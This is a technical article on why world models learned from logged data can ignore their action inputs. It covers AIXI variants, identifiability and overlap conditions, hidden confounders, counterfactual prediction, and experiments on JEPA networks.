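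Suppose the agent tries to predict what would happen if it moved left from 2. The hypothesis with the simulated controller gives this action probability zero, so the formula divides by zero. Demski and Garrabrant describe this problem for any agent that knows what it will do. A full joint mixture avoids it, because some of its programs give every action a positive probability. But the prediction then comes from programs in which the controller does something unexpected, and these may predict odd consequences. In their example, an agent is sure it always takes the left path unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It expects taking the right path to go badly, because it would then be insane, so it always goes left.

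On the track, one surviving program might include a controller that occasionally sends the wrong command, which the motor carries out, so it predicts 1 for moving left from 2. Another might include a log that occasionally records the wrong command while the motor moves as it always does, so it predicts 3 for the same move.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's predictor can fail even in a very simple environment. The agent outputs 0 or 1, receives the same number as its reward, and observes nothing else. The chronological prior handles this easily, because "copy the action" is a short program. Under the joint prior, for some sequence of actions, the probability of the correct next reward does not converge to 1, and the probability of the whole run of correct rewards falls towards zero.

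The proof uses a result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011). They studied sequences in which every even bit repeats the odd bit before it, a pattern they say any child would quickly learn. Their interest was in classification, where the labels may follow a simple rule even if no simple process generates the images. They showed that for some choices of the odd bits, the standard universal predictor never becomes reliably confident about the even ones. No computer program could generate such odd bits, so Wyeth and Hutter treat the actions as if an adversary had chosen them.

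The predictor fails by giving too much probability to the sequence ending, not to the wrong bit. Some programs stop or run forever without producing more output, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to less than 1. The usual correction is *normalisation*, which divides each probability by their sum. If the predictor gives 0.6 to the right bit, 0.001 to the wrong one and the rest to no further output, normalisation raises the right bit to 0.998. Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalised predictor learns the pattern, whatever the odd bits are. Any program that gets a predictable bit wrong can be cut off at its first mistake, and programs that stop in this way have a vanishing share of the total weight.

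Wyeth and Hutter extend this to agents. With normalisation, joint AIXI's predictor learns every deterministic environment in their class, for any sequence of actions. They suspect the result does not hold for random environments. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce the actions that make the unnormalised version fail, so the failure theorem does not show that joint AIXI behaves badly in practice.

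Both theorems apply to percepts that follow the actions the agent takes. Suppose the agent in the copying environment always outputs 1. It always receives 1, so the programs "copy the action" and "always give 1" both predict its percepts correctly. The normalised predictor correctly predicts another 1, but the theorem gives no guarantee about its prediction after a 0. The track example has the same gap, because its record contains no left move from 2.

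Self-AIXI, a variant from 2023, also predicts its own actions but uses one mixture of programs for its behaviour and another for the environment. Wyeth and Hutter show that if the weights of the two mixtures are independent, the percept predictions again come from the chronological prior, up to a constant factor. An action then has no effect on the weights of the environment programs. Joint AIXI is exposed to the problem because a single program can generate both the actions and the percepts.

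### Leaving actions out of the evidence

A learner can also use joint programs and change how it updates their weights. Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, proposes that an agent should treat its own actions as interventions and never as evidence. Let νₚ(o | h, a) be the probability that program p gives to observation o after history h and action a. With w(p) as the program's starting weight, its weight after t steps is proportional to

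w(p) · νₚ(o₁ | h₁, a₁) · νₚ(o₂ | h₂, a₂) · … · νₚ(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ).

Ordinary updating on the joint sequence would also multiply by the probability that p gave to each action. Ortega leaves those factors out. Taking an action therefore does not change the weights, and only the observation that follows can change them.

Ortega justifies the rule with a case in which two programs agree about how the world responds to every action but disagree about which actions the agent will take. If the actions counted as evidence, weight would shift towards the program that better predicted the agent's choices, although the agent had learned nothing about the world. On the track, the rule removes the factor of 59,049 that the simulated controller gained from ten steps.

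The rule does not count against the hard-wired model, which predicts every recorded position correctly, so its weight falls no faster than that of the true rule. The model loses all its weight once the agent moves left from 2 and observes the cart at 1. But Ortega's agent chooses its actions by sampling from what its current programs would do. If nearly all the weight is on programs that go right from 2, the agent will rarely go left and expose the error.

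A fixed record can also mislead a learner about what an action causes. Ortega distinguishes an agent's own actions from actions it sees someone else take, and counts only the latter as observations. For anyone fitting a model to the cart's log, the logged commands are observations. An observed action may reflect something that the demonstrator knew and the learner doesn't. For example, if an operator brakes only after seeing ice, braking and skidding will occur together in the log, and a learner that cannot see the ice may conclude that braking causes skids. Ortega describes the mistake as using the probability of an outcome given an observed action instead of its probability given an action set from outside.

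Meulemans and colleagues, however, see an advantage in letting an agent treat its own actions as evidence. They study agents that predict their own actions and percepts in one model. In a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same program, each copy can infer from its own choice what the other will choose, and both do better by cooperating. An agent that treats its choice as an independent intervention ignores this information and defects. The argument depends on the environment containing something that reasons like the agent. A cart on a track does not reason, so the agent's choice carries no information about how the motor will respond.

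### Program length on the track

The table below shows how a preference for short programs would choose between the models of the track. It gives each model as a Python expression, without spaces, and the number of characters in it. Here s is the position, a is −1 for left, 0 for stay and 1 for right, and // is division rounded down. The last column is for a longer track, numbered 0 to 999, with a controller that steers towards the middle in the same way.

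| Model | Expression for 10 positions | Left from 2 | Characters, 10 positions | Characters, 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table with actions | `{(0,1):1,…}[s,a]` | no entry | 91 | 12,288 |
| State-only table | `[1,2,3,4,5,4,5,6,7,8][s]` | 3 | 24 | 3,896 |
| Hard-wired, with controller and motor | `min(9,max(0,s+1-s//5*2))` | 3 | 24 | 28 |
| True rule | `min(9,max(0,s+a))` | 1 | 17 | 19 |
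| Hard-wired, merged | `s+1-s//5*2` | 3 | 10 | 12 |

The tables grow in proportion to the track, so a preference for short programs soon rules them out. The other three hardly grow at all, and the shortest of them ignores the action. If each character counts as 8 bits, the merged hard-wired model is 56 bits shorter than the true rule, so it gets about 7 × 10^16 times as much weight.

The hard-wired model is short because it drops the minimum and maximum, not because it simulates the controller. This controller never drives the cart into the end of the track, so a model that only has to predict this controller's behavior doesn't need them. The true rule does, because someone could push the cart left from 0. The version that keeps the controller and the motor separate is the true rule with the expression for the controller in place of a, which makes it 7 characters longer than the true rule.

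These counts depend on the language. Another language might have a built-in command for keeping a number within limits, which could make the true rule shorter than the merged model. In the theory of universal priors, changing the language alters every weight by at most a constant factor, but for programs this short, that factor can be large enough to change which model ranks higher. The ranking of the true rule against the merged model is therefore much less certain than the rejection of the tables on a long track.

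If the controller also stopped at certain positions, or reversed every seventh step, the hard-wired model would need extra characters for each added behaviour, while the true rule would stay the same length. If an operator chose each command at random, any program that had to reproduce the moves without reading them would need about 1.6 extra bits per move, or roughly 1,600 bits over a thousand moves. The true rule would not need these bits because it reads each move from its action input. A preference for short programs is therefore most likely to select a hard-wired model when the behaviour policy is simple and predictable, and such a policy also leaves the most untried actions in the record.

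## Why the record cannot tell these models apart

The hard-wired model of the cart fits the record because the controller chose every recorded action from the cart's position alone. In symbols, a = π(s) for every recorded transition, where π is a function that gives one action for each state. For any model f(s, a) of such a record, we can define a second model

g(s) = f(s, π(s)),

which takes only the state as input. On each recorded transition the action equals π(s), so g(s) and f(s, a) are the same prediction and have the same error. The total errors are therefore equal too.

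*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves this as Proposition 1 for models that predict whether a robot's attempt will succeed. The proof holds for any error measure that compares a prediction with the recorded outcome. If f is the true rule of the track, then g is the hard-wired model T(s, c(s)). f doesn't have to be accurate, since a poor model has an equally poor action-blind twin. Test data from the same controller cannot tell f and g apart, because that data also satisfies a = π(s).

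The proposition allows a model that ignores the action to fit the record, but Xu and colleagues stress that it does not show that a trained network learns to ignore the action. A network uses the same parameters in many states, so what it learns in one state can improve its predictions for untried actions in another. Nam and colleagues say only that a predictor may stop depending on the action, and only in regions of the state space where the data contain few different actions. A model could therefore use the action in one part of its environment and ignore it in another.

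### Counting the models that fit

On the track, a deterministic model assigns one of ten positions to each of 30 state-action pairs, so there are 10^30 such models. The record fixes ten of these entries and leaves the other 20 free, so 10^20 models fit it perfectly.

Only one of these models is action-blind at every position, because an action-blind model has to repeat the recorded result for all three actions. A fitting model picked at random would almost never be that one, so the count gives no reason to expect action-blindness. Choosing among the models requires something besides the record, such as the preference for short programs in the previous section or an assumption about how the cart moves. The table below gives the effect of some possible assumptions.

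| Assumption | Models that fit | Possible results of moving left from 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^20 | any position |
| No action moves the cart more than one place | 688,747,536 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Each action shifts the cart by a fixed amount, except where the track stops it | 19 | 1 |
| The action makes no difference | 1 | 3 |

The 19 models in the third row differ only in their predictions for "stay", which never occurs in the record. The assumptions in the last two rows each imply one position for the cart after it moves left from 2, and the two positions differ. Both assumptions fit all ten recorded transitions, so someone who has only the record must choose between them on other grounds.

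### Two outcomes from one state

A state-only model starts to make errors once the record contains two actions that led to different outcomes from the same state. Suppose we add a transition in which somebody moves the cart left from 2. The cart has now gone from 2 to both 3 and 1, so a state-only model's best prediction is the average, 2, which is off by one each time. Its mean squared error over the 11 transitions is 2/11, or about 0.18, while the true rule still has no error.

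Proposition 2 of Xu and colleagues gives the corresponding penalty for predictions of success and failure. The predictor outputs a *logit* f, a number that corresponds to a success probability of 1/(1 + e^(−f)). The loss on each observation is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome. Suppose n observations include m matched pairs. In each pair, the starting context is the same, but one action succeeded and a different one failed. No observation belongs to more than one pair.

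A state-only predictor has to give both members of a pair the same logit u. Its loss on the pair is

log(1 + e^(−u)) + log(1 + e^u),

which is smallest at u = 0, where the predictor gives success a probability of one half. The loss is then 2 log 2. Losses on the remaining observations cannot be negative, so the average loss over all n observations is at least

(2m/n) · log 2.

With n = 1,000 and m = 50, this is 0.1 × 0.693, or about 0.069 nats. A nat is the unit of loss for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. The state-only predictor loses one bit on each of the 100 paired observations, which averages to 0.1 bits over all 1,000 observations.

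A predictor that uses the action can do better. Let Δ be the logit it gives the successful action minus the logit it gives the failed one, and write the two logits as c + Δ/2 and c − Δ/2. For a fixed Δ, the loss on the pair is a convex function of c that has the same value at c and −c, so its minimum is at c = 0. The loss on the pair is therefore at least

2 log(1 + e^(−Δ/2)).

With Δ = 0, this is again 2 log 2, or 1.39 nats. With Δ = 4, the predictor can give the two actions success probabilities of 88% and 12%, and the value falls to 0.25 nats. The 50 pairs then contribute 0.013 nats to the average instead of 0.069.

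The penalty for ignoring the action depends on how common the pairs are. A single pair among 1,000 observations would raise the average loss by only 0.0014 nats, which is easy to overlook next to a model's other errors. A pair also penalizes ignoring the action only at its own position. Adding the left move from 2 to the track's record still leaves 10^19 deterministic models that fit, and one of them uses the action only at position 2.

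The proof also requires the two contexts in a pair to be identical. Xu and colleagues, who use the result to motivate training robot models on altered actions, call this an idealisation because replaying a demonstration on a physical robot may not reproduce the same state. Even a small difference matters because the proposition allows the state-only predictor to be any function of the context. If the starting images of two runs differ by one pixel, the predictor can use that pixel to predict success for one run and failure for the other, and so avoid the penalty.

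### Random exploration

Matched pairs can also arise by chance if the controller sometimes acts at random. Suppose that at each step the track's controller has a 10% chance of choosing uniformly among left, stay and right. The random choice agrees with the controller's usual action a third of the time, so the hard-wired model is still right on

0.9 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 93.3%

of transitions. In a noisier environment an engineer could easily take the other 6.7% for unavoidable error.

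At position 2, the best action-blind model of this record predicts position 3 with probability 28/30, and positions 1 and 2 with probability 1/30 each. Its average loss there is 0.29 nats, while a model that uses the action can reach zero. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, describes this gap in general terms as the conditional mutual information between the action and the outcome, which measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome once the history is known. The gap depends on which actions we use for evaluation. At position 2 it is zero under the original controller, 0.29 nats with 10% exploration, and 1.10 nats if all three actions are equally likely. The same action-blind predictor can therefore look perfect on one set of data and poor on another from the same track.

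A particular untried action may take many visits to observe. On each visit to position 2, the exploring controller moves left with probability 1/30, so the chance that this pair is still missing after 100 visits is (29/30)^100, or about 3.4%. If the cart visits every position 100 times, the record has roughly an even chance of containing all 20 missing pairs.

But in one long run the cart visits some positions far more often than others, because the controller keeps returning it to the middle. The cart is at position 2 about once in 1,600 steps and at position 0 about once in 1.3 million. A hundred visits to position 0 would take about 127 million steps. Starting new episodes at the ends of the track, as in the original record, is much quicker.

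A single deliberate trial can help more than any amount of additional data from the old controller. Yu proves this with a family of two-action environments. Any learner that receives only the record falls short of the best possible result in at least one of them, even if it knows the record's exact distribution. One informative trial makes the best result possible in all of them. For example, suppose a machine has two buttons, and the record contains only presses of the first, which gives a reward of 1. The second gives either 0 or 2. If the learner presses the second button with probability q, its average loss is q when that button gives 0 and 1 − q when it gives 2, so the worst-case loss is at least one half for any q. After one trial press of the second button, the learner knows which reward it gives and can choose the better button from then on.

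### Excitation in linear systems

Control engineers have studied the same problem in *system identification*, the estimation of a system's equations from experiments. Their standard case is a linear system,

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t),

where x is the state, u is the action, and the matrices A and B are unknown. B contains the immediate effect of the action, so a model with B = 0 is action-blind.

Suppose the state has d components and the action has k. van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2023), in *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control*, arrange the recorded states and actions in a matrix with d + k rows and one column for each time step. The data determine A and B uniquely if and only if this matrix has rank d + k, which means that no row is a linear combination of the others. If a controller always sets u = Kx for some fixed matrix K, the action rows are combinations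 of the state rows, and the condition fails however long the record is. The recorded transitions then satisfy

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B K x(t) = (A + BK) x(t),

so a model with A + BK in place of A, and zero in place of B, fits them exactly. This is the linear form of the hard-wired model.

One of the paper's examples contains such a model. The true system has A = [1.5, 0; 1, 0.5] and B = [1; 0], with semicolons separating the rows. It starts at (1, 0), receives the action −1 twice, and moves to (0.5, 1) and then (−0.25, 1). Van Waarde and colleagues write out every linear system that agrees with these data. One of them has A = [0.5, −0.5; 1, 0.5] and B = 0.

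If both systems start from (1, 0) with all actions set to zero, the first component grows to about 58 after ten steps in the true system but is about −0.24 in the action-blind model. The difference arises because the model's A already includes the stabilising effect of the recorded actions.

Yet the same two transitions are enough to find a controller that stabilises the true system. The rule u = −x₁ − 0.5x₂ makes the state shrink towards zero in every linear system that fits the data, including the true one. It is the only linear rule with this guarantee, and it reproduces both recorded actions. More generally, the paper proves that a guaranteed stabilising rule can use only state-action pairs that are linear combinations of the recorded ones, and all the fitting models predict the same next state for those pairs. One can therefore know that a controller will work without knowing what any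 other action would do.

Engineers avoid the problem by choosing inputs that vary enough. For a single input, each stretch of L consecutive values forms one column of a matrix. The input is *persistently exciting* of order L if no row of this matrix is a linear combination of the others. In a noise-free system whose inputs can steer it to any state, order d + 1 is enough for the data to determine A and B. In the example d is 2, so order 3 is enough, which takes at least five values. The constant input −1 has order 1 no matter how long it continues.

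Engineers often cannot switch off the controller during an experiment because the system would become unstable, but they can add a small varying signal to its commands. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022) extends its results on learning from random inputs to a controller of the form u = Kx + η, where η is random noise. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) proves a similar result for models that predict a system's output from its past outputs, inputs and noise. Adding a bounded signal with a high enough order of excitation makes the data sufficient to identify the model, even while the controller keeps the system at a constant target.

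*Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (2026) shows that identification can fail even with varied inputs if some part of the state starts at zero and no input can move it. That part stays at zero throughout the experiment, so the data don't show how it would behave at other values.

### Actions chosen on hidden information

So far, the actions in the data have lacked variety. Varied actions can also mislead a model if they depend on something hidden from it, as with the operator in the previous section, who brakes only after seeing ice.

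Suppose that on half of all steps a gust of wind pushes the cart one place to the left. An operator beside the track can feel the gust, but the record does not include it. To keep the cart at position 2, the operator moves right when there is a gust and stays when there isn't. The table below shows where the cart ends up in each case.

| Action at position 2 | No gust | Gust |
|---|---|---|
| stay | 2 (recorded) | 1 |
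| right | 3 | 2 (recorded) |

At position 2, the record contains both actions equally often, and the cart ends at 2 after either one. The best-fitting model therefore predicts 2 for both. It has no error on the record, but its predictions at this position ignore the action, even though it received the action in training. Moving right does shift the cart by one place, but the operator used that shift to cancel the wind.

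If we set the action from outside, choosing "right" without knowing about the wind, the cart ends at 3 half the time and at 2 the other half. A model that correctly predicts this has a loss of 0.69 nats on each recorded transition, because the recorded outcome is always 2. Under Proposition 1, the true rule and its action-blind twin fit the record equally well, but here the wrong model fits it better.

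The difference is between conditioning on an action and intervening. Let w stand for the hidden facts, h for the history available to the model, and s′ for the next state. A model fitted to the record learns

p(s′ | h, a) = Σ_w p(s′ | h, w, a) · p(w | h, a),

while the effect of setting the action is

p(s′ | h, do(a)) = Σ_w p(s′ | h, w, a) · p(w | h).

The notation do(a) marks an intervention. The formulas differ only in the last factor. In the record, "right" always comes with a gust, so p(gust | right) is 1. Choosing "right" ourselves doesn't cause a gust, so the correct probability of a gust is one half.

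The two distributions are therefore the same if the action provides no information about the hidden facts beyond the history. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) give this condition for driving models in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) prove the equality for robots that handle objects in *WhatIf*, and add that it covers only actions that occur in the record for the given history.

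Hidden facts cause this problem only when they also influence the choice of action. Suppose a robot pushes the box from the first section, whose weight the camera does not show. If the robot chooses how hard to push from the same images the model receives, its choice reveals nothing more about the weight. The model's predictions are uncertain, but they correctly average over the possible weights. But if a human operator has already lifted the box, they will tend to push heavier boxes harder, and the model may predict that pushing harder achieves little. Yang and colleagues point out that people often confuse these two situations.

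A hidden cause can also make a useless action look effective. Yu compares two environments in which a hidden variable Z always determines the action, so that A = Z. In the first, the outcome copies the action, and in the second, it copies Z. The records are identical because the action and the outcome always match. If someone sets the action to 1, the outcome is always 1 in the first environment but still follows Z in the second. A model that predicts "the outcome equals the action" fits both records perfectly and changes its prediction whenever the action changes. It would pass a test of action sensitivity but be wrong about what the action does in the second environment.

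Yang and colleagues list several remedies, including random exploration and recording the information that the operator used. For exploration to work here, the log has to mark which actions were random. Suppose that on 10% of steps a random choice among the three actions replaces the operator's. Most of the moves to the right in the record still come from the operator reacting to a gust. Only 1 in 29 of them ends at position 3, so a model fitted to the whole record gives that outcome a probability of 3.4% instead of 50%, however long the record is. Among the randomly chosen moves to the right, half end at 3. This differs from the earlier problem of untried actions, where a little exploration was enough if it went on for long enough.

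### Overlap

Researchers in medicine and the social sciences face both problems when they estimate the effect of a treatment from records instead of an experiment. They usually make two assumptions. *Unconfoundedness* means that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, who received the treatment is as good as random. *Overlap*, which Rosenbaum and Rubin set out in 1983, means that everyone had some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it. If e(x) is the probability of treatment for people with characteristics x, overlap requires

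0 < e(x) < 1.

For a world model, the characteristics are the state or history, and the treatment is the action. The original track record fails this condition at all ten positions. The record with the hidden wind meets the condition at position 2 for staying and moving right, but it fails unconfoundedness.

Making one assumption more plausible can make the other less plausible. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, explain that recording more characteristics leaves fewer hidden causes but also makes it easier to predict exactly who received the treatment. World models face this problem because they take in whole images and long histories. If we added the wind to the cart's record, the operator's choice would no longer depend on anything hidden, but it would become a function of the recorded state, so Proposition 1 would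 apply again. *Counterfactual World Models* describes the same conflict for a boat. A skipper who feels the current and steers against it acts on information hidden from the model. An autopilot that steers from the model's camera does not, but if it is deterministic, it takes only one action in each situation.

Estimates usually need a stronger condition, *strict overlap*, under which e(x) stays between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above zero. The variance of the best possible estimate includes terms divided by e(x) and 1 − e(x), so estimates become very noisy when one option is rare. D'Amour and colleagues prove that under strict overlap no classifier can predict the treatment from the characteristics with accuracy above 1 − η. An engineer can use this bound to check a record with two actions. If a classifier predicts the logged action from the state with 99% accuracy, η can be at most 0.01,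 so in some states one action has a probability of about 1% or less.

Strict overlap is demanding when the state is an image. Suppose a record contains two actions equally often, and neither ever has a probability below 10%. According to one of the paper's bounds, the pixels together can then provide at most 1.76 nats of evidence, on average, about which action was taken, however many pixels there are. Few logs of skilled operators seem likely to stay within this limit, since the operator's action usually depends heavily on what is in view.

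Assumptions about the outcomes can make up for missing overlap, as assuming fixed shifts did on the track. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) proves that some such assumption is necessary. If, for some people, two different outcomes of treatment could never appear in the data, and nothing restricts how likely each outcome is, some studies cannot determine the treatment's effect. For the cart, ending at 1 and ending at 3 are two such outcomes of moving left from 2.

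### One particular past event

Even a model that correctly predicts the effect of every intervention may be unable to answer an individual counterfactual.

In the windy example, the operator moved right from 2 and the cart ended at 2. Without wind it would have reached 3, so there must have been a gust. If the operator had stayed, the same gust would have left the cart at 1. Judea Pearl named the three steps of this reasoning abduction, action and prediction. We work out the hidden facts from what happened, change the action, and predict the result with those facts held fixed. A model that averages over the wind skips the first step, so it predicts 1 or 2 with equal probability.

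Zhang and colleagues argue that people often ask driving models this kind of question without giving them the information needed to answer it. In their example, a car is approaching a junction when another car comes out of a side street. An investigator wants to know what the camera would have recorded if the first car had accelerated. The usual method gives the model the new trajectory and the video from before the other car appeared. Nothing in that input shows that the other car is coming, so even a perfect model could only treat its arrival as one possibility.

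To measure the effect, the researchers built 186 cases in CARLA, a driving simulator, where they could run the same scene again with a different action. They scored each predicted video by its similarity to two reference videos. A score of 1 means the video matches the true alternative, and 0 means it matches a run in which the event never happened. On one of the two similarity measures, the driving models Vista and DrivingWorld averaged 0.38 and 0.31. When the researchers also supplied what the recorded video showed after the action, shifted to the new camera position, the scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67. The models had not changed, so much of the shortfall came from missing information. A low score in this test is therefore not evidence that a model ignores its action input. The test covers only the first second after the action changes, and the other vehicles follow fixed scripts, so it does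 not include drivers who react.

The first of Pearl's steps worked for the cart because we knew how the wind acts. Without such knowledge, even unlimited experiments may not tell us what a different action would have done. *Counterfactual World Models* gives an example with a hidden number U, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Action a always produces the outcome U. In one version of the world, action a′ also produces U, and in another it produces 1 − U. Each action has the same distribution of outcomes in both versions, so no number of trials can tell them apart. But if somebody took action a and got 0.9, a′ would have produced 0.9 in one version and 0.1 in the other. A record cannot show which version is true if each event includes the result of only one action.

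The paper proposes a rule for cases where the action and the disturbance act as separate forces. The rule adds the model's predicted difference between the two actions to the outcome that occurred. For the windy cart, an interventional model predicts an average position of 1.5 after staying and 2.5 after moving right. Switching from moving right to staying therefore changes the prediction by −1, and adding this to the observed position of 2 gives 1, the right answer. The rule still depends on having the correct effect of each action. The model fitted to the operator's record predicts 2 for both actions, so the difference is zero and the rule gives 2.

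In four simulated physical systems, the models explained 38–46% of the variation in the true alternative outcomes without the rule and 86–96% with it. The rule does badly when the disturbance changes the strength of the action, as when a worn motor delivers only part of each command. In two simulators with such a fault, its squared error was about twice that of a prediction that ignored the observed outcome, even though the researchers gave the rule accurate average effects for every action.

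## How neural networks come to ignore the action input

Training sometimes produces the action-blind models that the equal-fit proof allows. In several experiments from 2026, networks ignored or nearly ignored the action even though the action input worked. Gaps in the record were only part of the cause. For some of these networks, using the action would have improved the fit very little, because of how they obtained their training targets or because the action's effects barely showed in the observations.

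### Predicting encodings instead of images

Most of these experiments use a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. A JEPA world model predicts a compressed description of the next image instead of the image itself, so it does not have to reproduce details that are irrelevant to control. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, set out the common recipe. An *encoder* E turns an observation o into a list of numbers, its *encoding*. A *predictor* P takes the encoding and the action and predicts the encoding of the next observation. Training reduces the error

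‖P(E(oₜ), aₜ) − E(oₜ₊₁)‖².

In many versions, a second copy of the encoder, called the *target encoder*, computes the last term. Its weights are a slow moving average of the first encoder's weights, and the error does not adjust them directly.

A model that predicts images has fixed targets, but a JEPA that trains its own encoder can also lower its error by making the targets easier to predict. In the extreme case, known as *collapse*, the encoder gives every observation the same encoding, the predictor always returns that encoding, and the error is zero. Developers prevent this by using a pretrained encoder that stays fixed, or by adding a penalty that keeps the encodings spread out.

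A JEPA can lose the effect of the action without collapsing completely. Suppose the cart on the track moves left or right at random, and each episode stops before it runs into an end. Every move then takes the cart from an even position to an odd one, or back. If the encoder stores only whether the position is even or odd, the predictor can always be right by returning the opposite value. It doesn't need the action, even though both actions occur at the same positions. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) proves more generally that if two actions lead from one state to distinguishable outcomes with the same encoding, a predictor can reach zero error by returning that encoding for both actions.

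When the same state can lead to two outcomes, a model that sees only the state cannot predict both, so it is penalized. This penalty depends on the targets being fixed, as positions are. A JEPA learns its targets, so it can avoid the penalty by no longer encoding the difference between the outcomes.

### Targets from the recorded future

Radha and Goktas (2026), in *UWM-JEPA*, measured how the choice of target affects a JEPA's use of the action. Their model makes this unusually easy to measure. Its encoding ρ is a density matrix of 16 by 16 numbers, a tool from quantum mechanics that can represent several possible hidden states with different weights. The predictor advances it by one step as follows:

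H(a) = H₀ + a·H₁

U(a) = exp(−iH(a)Δt)

ρ′ = U(a) ρ U(a)†

The dagger stands for the conjugate transpose. The action is a whole number from −2 to 2. H₀ determines how the encoding changes when the action is zero, and H₁ determines the effect of the action. Training adjusts both matrices. If H₁ were zero, the model would ignore the action, so the size of H₁ relative to H₀ indicates how much the model uses the action.

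With the usual target, the target encoder's encoding of the recorded future, this ratio ended at about 0.03. Even the strongest action changed H by only about 6% of the size of H₀. Radha and Goktas explain that the future given to the target encoder already contains the action's effect, so the predictor can match the encoder's output without using the action separately.

They then changed the predictor's target. At each training step, they ran the simulator from the current state with a new random sequence of actions and encoded the simulated future. The predictor received the same actions and had to match that encoding. Under these *counterfactual targets*, the ratio rose to 1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.15 over three training runs.

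The explanation for the low ratio seems incomplete, because the predictor never receives the recorded future as input. If the action affected the target in a way the history did not reveal, ignoring it would still cause an error. If the recorded actions had been drawn at random the same way as the new ones, both methods would have given the network statistically the same training data. The difference between 0.03 and 1.00 therefore suggests that the recorded actions were easier to predict from the history, or varied less, although other details of training may have contributed.

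A large H₁ does not guarantee that the model uses the action correctly, so Radha and Goktas also tested its predictions. The model carried its encoding forward five steps under a given action sequence, without an observation at the end. A linear readout then classified a hidden velocity as positive or not from the predicted encoding. They compared the model with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design for processing sequences, which had the same number of trainable parameters and used the same counterfactual targets. The table gives the share of correct answers.

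| Actions supplied | UWM-JEPA | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.770 | 0.530 |
| None | 0.733 | 0.530 |
| Shuffled | 0.685 | 0.530 |
| Wrong | 0.639 | 0.530 |

UWM-JEPA's accuracy falls when the actions are wrong, as it should. But its accuracy is still 0.733 without any actions, and the correct actions add less than four percentage points, so most of its success comes from the history.

The LSTM gave the same answer for all 500 test cases in all three training runs, and that answer was right for 265 of them. Better targets were therefore not enough. To find out why, Radha and Goktas trained an LSTM directly on the velocity question instead of on encodings. It reached 0.960 with the correct actions and 0.867 with wrong ones, so the action input worked and the network was large enough for the task. They also trained a larger LSTM on the counterfactual targets. The readout was right 87% of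 the time from encodings the target encoder made after seeing the future, but only 48% of the time from the LSTM's predictions of those encodings. The predictor lost the information when it carried the encoding forward.

In a separate comparison, a linear readout of the encodings explained 90% of the variation in hidden velocity for UWM-JEPA and 89% for the LSTM, so a better encoder doesn't explain UWM-JEPA's advantage either. Counterfactual targets also require a simulator that can start from any recorded state, and someone with a set of robot videos usually doesn't have one.

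### Effects too small to see

A model may also ignore the action because the action barely changes what the model observes. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (Subramanian, 2026) studied this with a small JEPA and a simulator of soft, two-dimensional objects. Each action specifies where and how hard to push an object. The model receives 64-by-64-pixel images of the material's density and velocity, with each value rounded to one of 256 levels.

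At 3,000 points in 200 test episodes, Subramanian copied the simulator's complete state. One copy received the recorded action and the other an action from a different episode. Subramanian then followed the difference between the copies through the object's particles, the image, the target encoder's encoding and the predictor's output.

After one step, 41.5% of the image pairs were identical, although the particles had moved differently in all of them. The median difference in position over all pairs was less than a thousandth of a pixel. About a third of the pairs were still identical after three or five steps. When the target images are identical, no predictor could learn to distinguish the two actions, and none should. Similarly, a perfect model of the track predicts that a cart at 0 will remain there whether the action is to move left or to stay.

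Subramanian then looked only at the 579 pairs with the clearest visible differences and, for each pair, divided the squared change in the predictor's output by the squared change in the target encoding. The median ratios in two training runs were 0.0051 and 0.0217. Because the distances are squared, these ratios mean the predictor's output moved about 7% and 15% as far as the target did. The predictor's outputs varied more overall than the targets, so a difference in scale doesn't explain the weak response, and correcting for it made the ratios even smaller.

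Subramanian tested whether the predictor responds weakly to all its inputs by keeping the action fixed and moving the current encoding in a random direction, by the same distance as the target had moved. The squared change in the predictor's output was 190 and 53 times as large as when the action changed. The predictor can therefore respond to its other input, but the exact factors are hard to interpret because a random move may produce an encoding that no real image would have.

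The order of these tests matters because each result depends on the ones before it. A common shortcut is to give a model the wrong actions and see whether its error rises. Here the error changed by less than 0.04% in each of four training runs, and in one of them it fell. Someone with only that result might have blamed the predictor for every pair, including the 41.5% in which the images showed no difference. The remedy also depends on where the difference disappears. If it never reaches the image, an engineer needs stronger actions, longer intervals or a more precise sensor. If it reaches the image but not the encoding, the encoder needs different training. The predictor is at fault only if the difference reaches the target encoding and the prediction still doesn't change.

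A predictor can learn to neglect the action when the action's effects are small. In the first training run, the target encodings of a clearly visible pair typically differed by about 0.0004 in mean squared distance, while the predictor's error after one step was about 0.075. Learning the action's effect perfectly would probably have reduced that error by less than 1%. Subramanian also trained four models without action input, and after ten steps two of them had lower errors than the corresponding models with action input.

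These results come from one simulator that damps motion strongly, so velocity falls by about half between observations even without other forces. The detailed comparison covers only two trained models and measures how far the prediction moves, not whether it moves in the right direction. Subramanian suggests retraining with stronger or longer-lasting actions to see how much of the weak response is specific to this setting.

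### Ways of feeding in the action

Engineers can connect the action to a predictor in several ways, and some give it more influence than others. Terver and colleagues compare three main designs:

- *Feature conditioning* appends the numbers that describe the action to those that describe the image.
- *Sequence conditioning* supplies the action as a separate item, or token, in the sequence that the predictor processes, alongside the tokens for parts of the image.
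- *Adaptive layer normalisation* (AdaLN) uses the action to rescale and shift the values inside each layer.

In the last design, a layer first brings its values h to a standard mean and spread, and the action then determines two further adjustments, γ and β:

h → (1 + γ(a)) · norm(h) + β(a).

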